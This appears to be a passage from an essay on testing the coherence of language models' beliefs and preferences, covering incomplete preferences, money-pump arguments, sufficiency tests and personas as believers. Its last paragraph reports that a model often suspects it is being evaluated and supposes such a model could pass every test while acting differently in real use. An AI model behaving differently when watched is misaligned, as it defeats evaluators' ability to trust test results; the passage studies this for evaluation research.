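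A separate argument against incomplete preferences is that they can leave an agent worse off. Suppose the patient has a place booked for the surgery with the shorter stay. Someone offers to swap it for the drugs, and she accepts, since she has no preference between the two. Someone then offers to swap the drugs for the surgery with the longer stay, and she accepts for the same reason. She now has a worse option than the one she started with. Thornley answers that she can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap and keep the drugs.

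The rule works only for an agent that remembers what it has given up. A language model that receives each offer in a new conversation can't follow the rule, so two people could get it to make the swaps that the patient avoided.

Some respondents rejected Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem as too narrow. On a looser definition, a coherence theorem is any result showing that an agent that avoids a certain kind of mistake has a certain kind of coherence. De Finetti's theorem clearly qualifies. One commenter called the essay's title "straightforwardly wrong" and said that critics needed a more compelling case against completeness. Coherence theorems do exist on the looser definition, but that doesn't establish that every agent must maximise expected utility or risk a needless loss. Thornley later framed the question as whether sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the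 four axioms.

Levine suggests that competition may remove agents with exploitable preferences, such as one that keeps paying to trade around a cycle. This is a reason to expect transitivity, but much less of a reason to expect completeness if agents can protect themselves with a rule like Thornley's.

John Wentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, uses a setting where each action fully determines what happens next and only the final state matters to the agent. Suppose an agent ends up at X when it could have reached Y, and from another starting point ends up at Y when it could have reached X. No strict ranking of X and Y explains both outcomes, but if the agent can't rank them, it has lost nothing by its own standards. Because the agent always knows what its actions will do, an observer would learn nothing about uncertain beliefs from its choices.

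### Which tests rely on the disputed assumptions

The table shows which tests a reasonable agent might fail only because it can't rank some options or dislikes unknown odds.

| Test | Can incomplete preferences cause a failure? | Can a dislike of unknown odds cause a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of probability, including Dutch books | No | Yes, if the agent reports one end of a range |
| GARP | Yes | No |
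| Echenique and Saito's axiom | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficiency | Yes, if details in the record settle the open choices | Yes, if patients with unclear risks have a different disease rate |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes |

Thornley's argument doesn't affect the tests of stated probabilities, because they don't involve preferences, but it does apply to the shopper who violated GARP. If she can't rank her two baskets, even with a dollar's worth of extra food added to one, she never passed up anything she preferred. A dislike of unknown odds can't cause a GARP failure, because an option's worst-case value is itself a utility function, and GARP allows any utility function that always favours larger payoffs.

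Incomplete preferences also make tie-breaking a bigger problem for the sufficiency test. Indifference matters little because it occurs at only one probability. But an agent might be unable to rank diagnosing and deferring at any probability from 0.3 to 0.5, and choose between them based on the patient's age. If older patients are ill more often than the agent realises, it will fail the test throughout that range even though it reports its beliefs honestly.

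Some of the failures that Ajayi and colleagues found may have a similar cause. A model that can't rank a rare bird's recovery against a new law might choose the recovery 11 times out of 20 when it happens in one country and 9 times out of 20 when it happens in two. That counts as a failure, even though the model may clearly prefer the larger recovery when comparing the two directly, as the models nearly always preferred the larger one. But incomplete preferences can't explain all the failures, because on most ladders a version's position helped predict the models' choices.

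### Whose belief is it?

All these tests attribute a set of answers to one agent, and with a language model it isn't obvious what that agent is. Beckmann and Butlin take three candidates seriously:

- The *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- A stretch of one conversation in which the model has a single *persona*, meaning a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits.
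- The machinery in the model that produces a given persona, in every conversation where that persona appears.

They reject the trained model as a whole because its behaviour varies too much between contexts, unless training ever leaves it with only one persona.

Suppose the two agents in the opening example are personas of the same model. When both state a probability of 0.4, the first diagnoses and the second defers. The model adopts the first persona when it reads emergency notes and the second when it reads letters from a clinic.

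| Persona | Patients given a probability of 0.4 | Patients with the disease | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from emergency notes | 100 | 60 | Diagnose |
| Second, from clinic letters | 100 | 20 | Defer |

Each persona is coherent, although its probabilities are inaccurate. It makes the same decision for every patient it gives a probability of 0.4, so it passes the sufficiency test. An examiner who pools the 200 cases will find that 60% of the diagnosed patients are ill but only 20% of the deferred ones are, and will conclude that the model's stated probabilities leave something out.

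Pooling answers from different personas can also create a Dutch book. Suppose one persona gives a patient a 0.6 chance of being ill and a 0.4 chance of being well, while another gives 0.3 and 0.7. If a question about illness brings out the first persona and a question about health brings out the second, the examiner will record 0.6 for ill and 0.7 for well, which add up to 1.3.

Andrews's advice to keep the model's role fixed would avoid this, but the result then applies only to that role. A difference in role also justifies different preferences more easily than different probabilities. It would be odd for a pensioner and a venture capitalist with the same evidence to disagree about how likely a company is to fail. Wilder leaves open whether a model is a platform that simulates several agents or a single agent with beliefs beneath its personas. If it is a single agent, contradictions between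 personas might count against it.

Evidence from models' activations suggests that a persona's effect on what a model represents as true depends on how deeply the model adopts it. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which the direction in a model's activations that marks claims as true or false changed with the persona. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that ordinary role-play, such as imitating a historical figure, left these representations largely intact. Telling a model to act as a forecaster may therefore have little effect on what it represents as true.

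A persona can also change within a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They edited the stored activations from its earlier replies to make them more like those of its usual assistant persona, then asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it, although the visible text of the conversation was the same.

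If each conversation has its own believer, Yamin and colleagues are comparing one believer's report with another's decision. A failure could then mean that the two disagree about the patient, even if each is coherent and honest. A pass would show that separate conversations tend to reach the same view from the same record. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's answers agree more closely after the same reasoning, which suggests that some such disagreement occurs.

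A model may also adopt a different persona with an examiner than with a doctor. The UK AI Security Institute has found that a recent model often considers the possibility that it is being evaluated. A model that suspects a test may not change its answers, but if it changes them consistently, it could pass every test described here and still act on different probabilities in a hospital.
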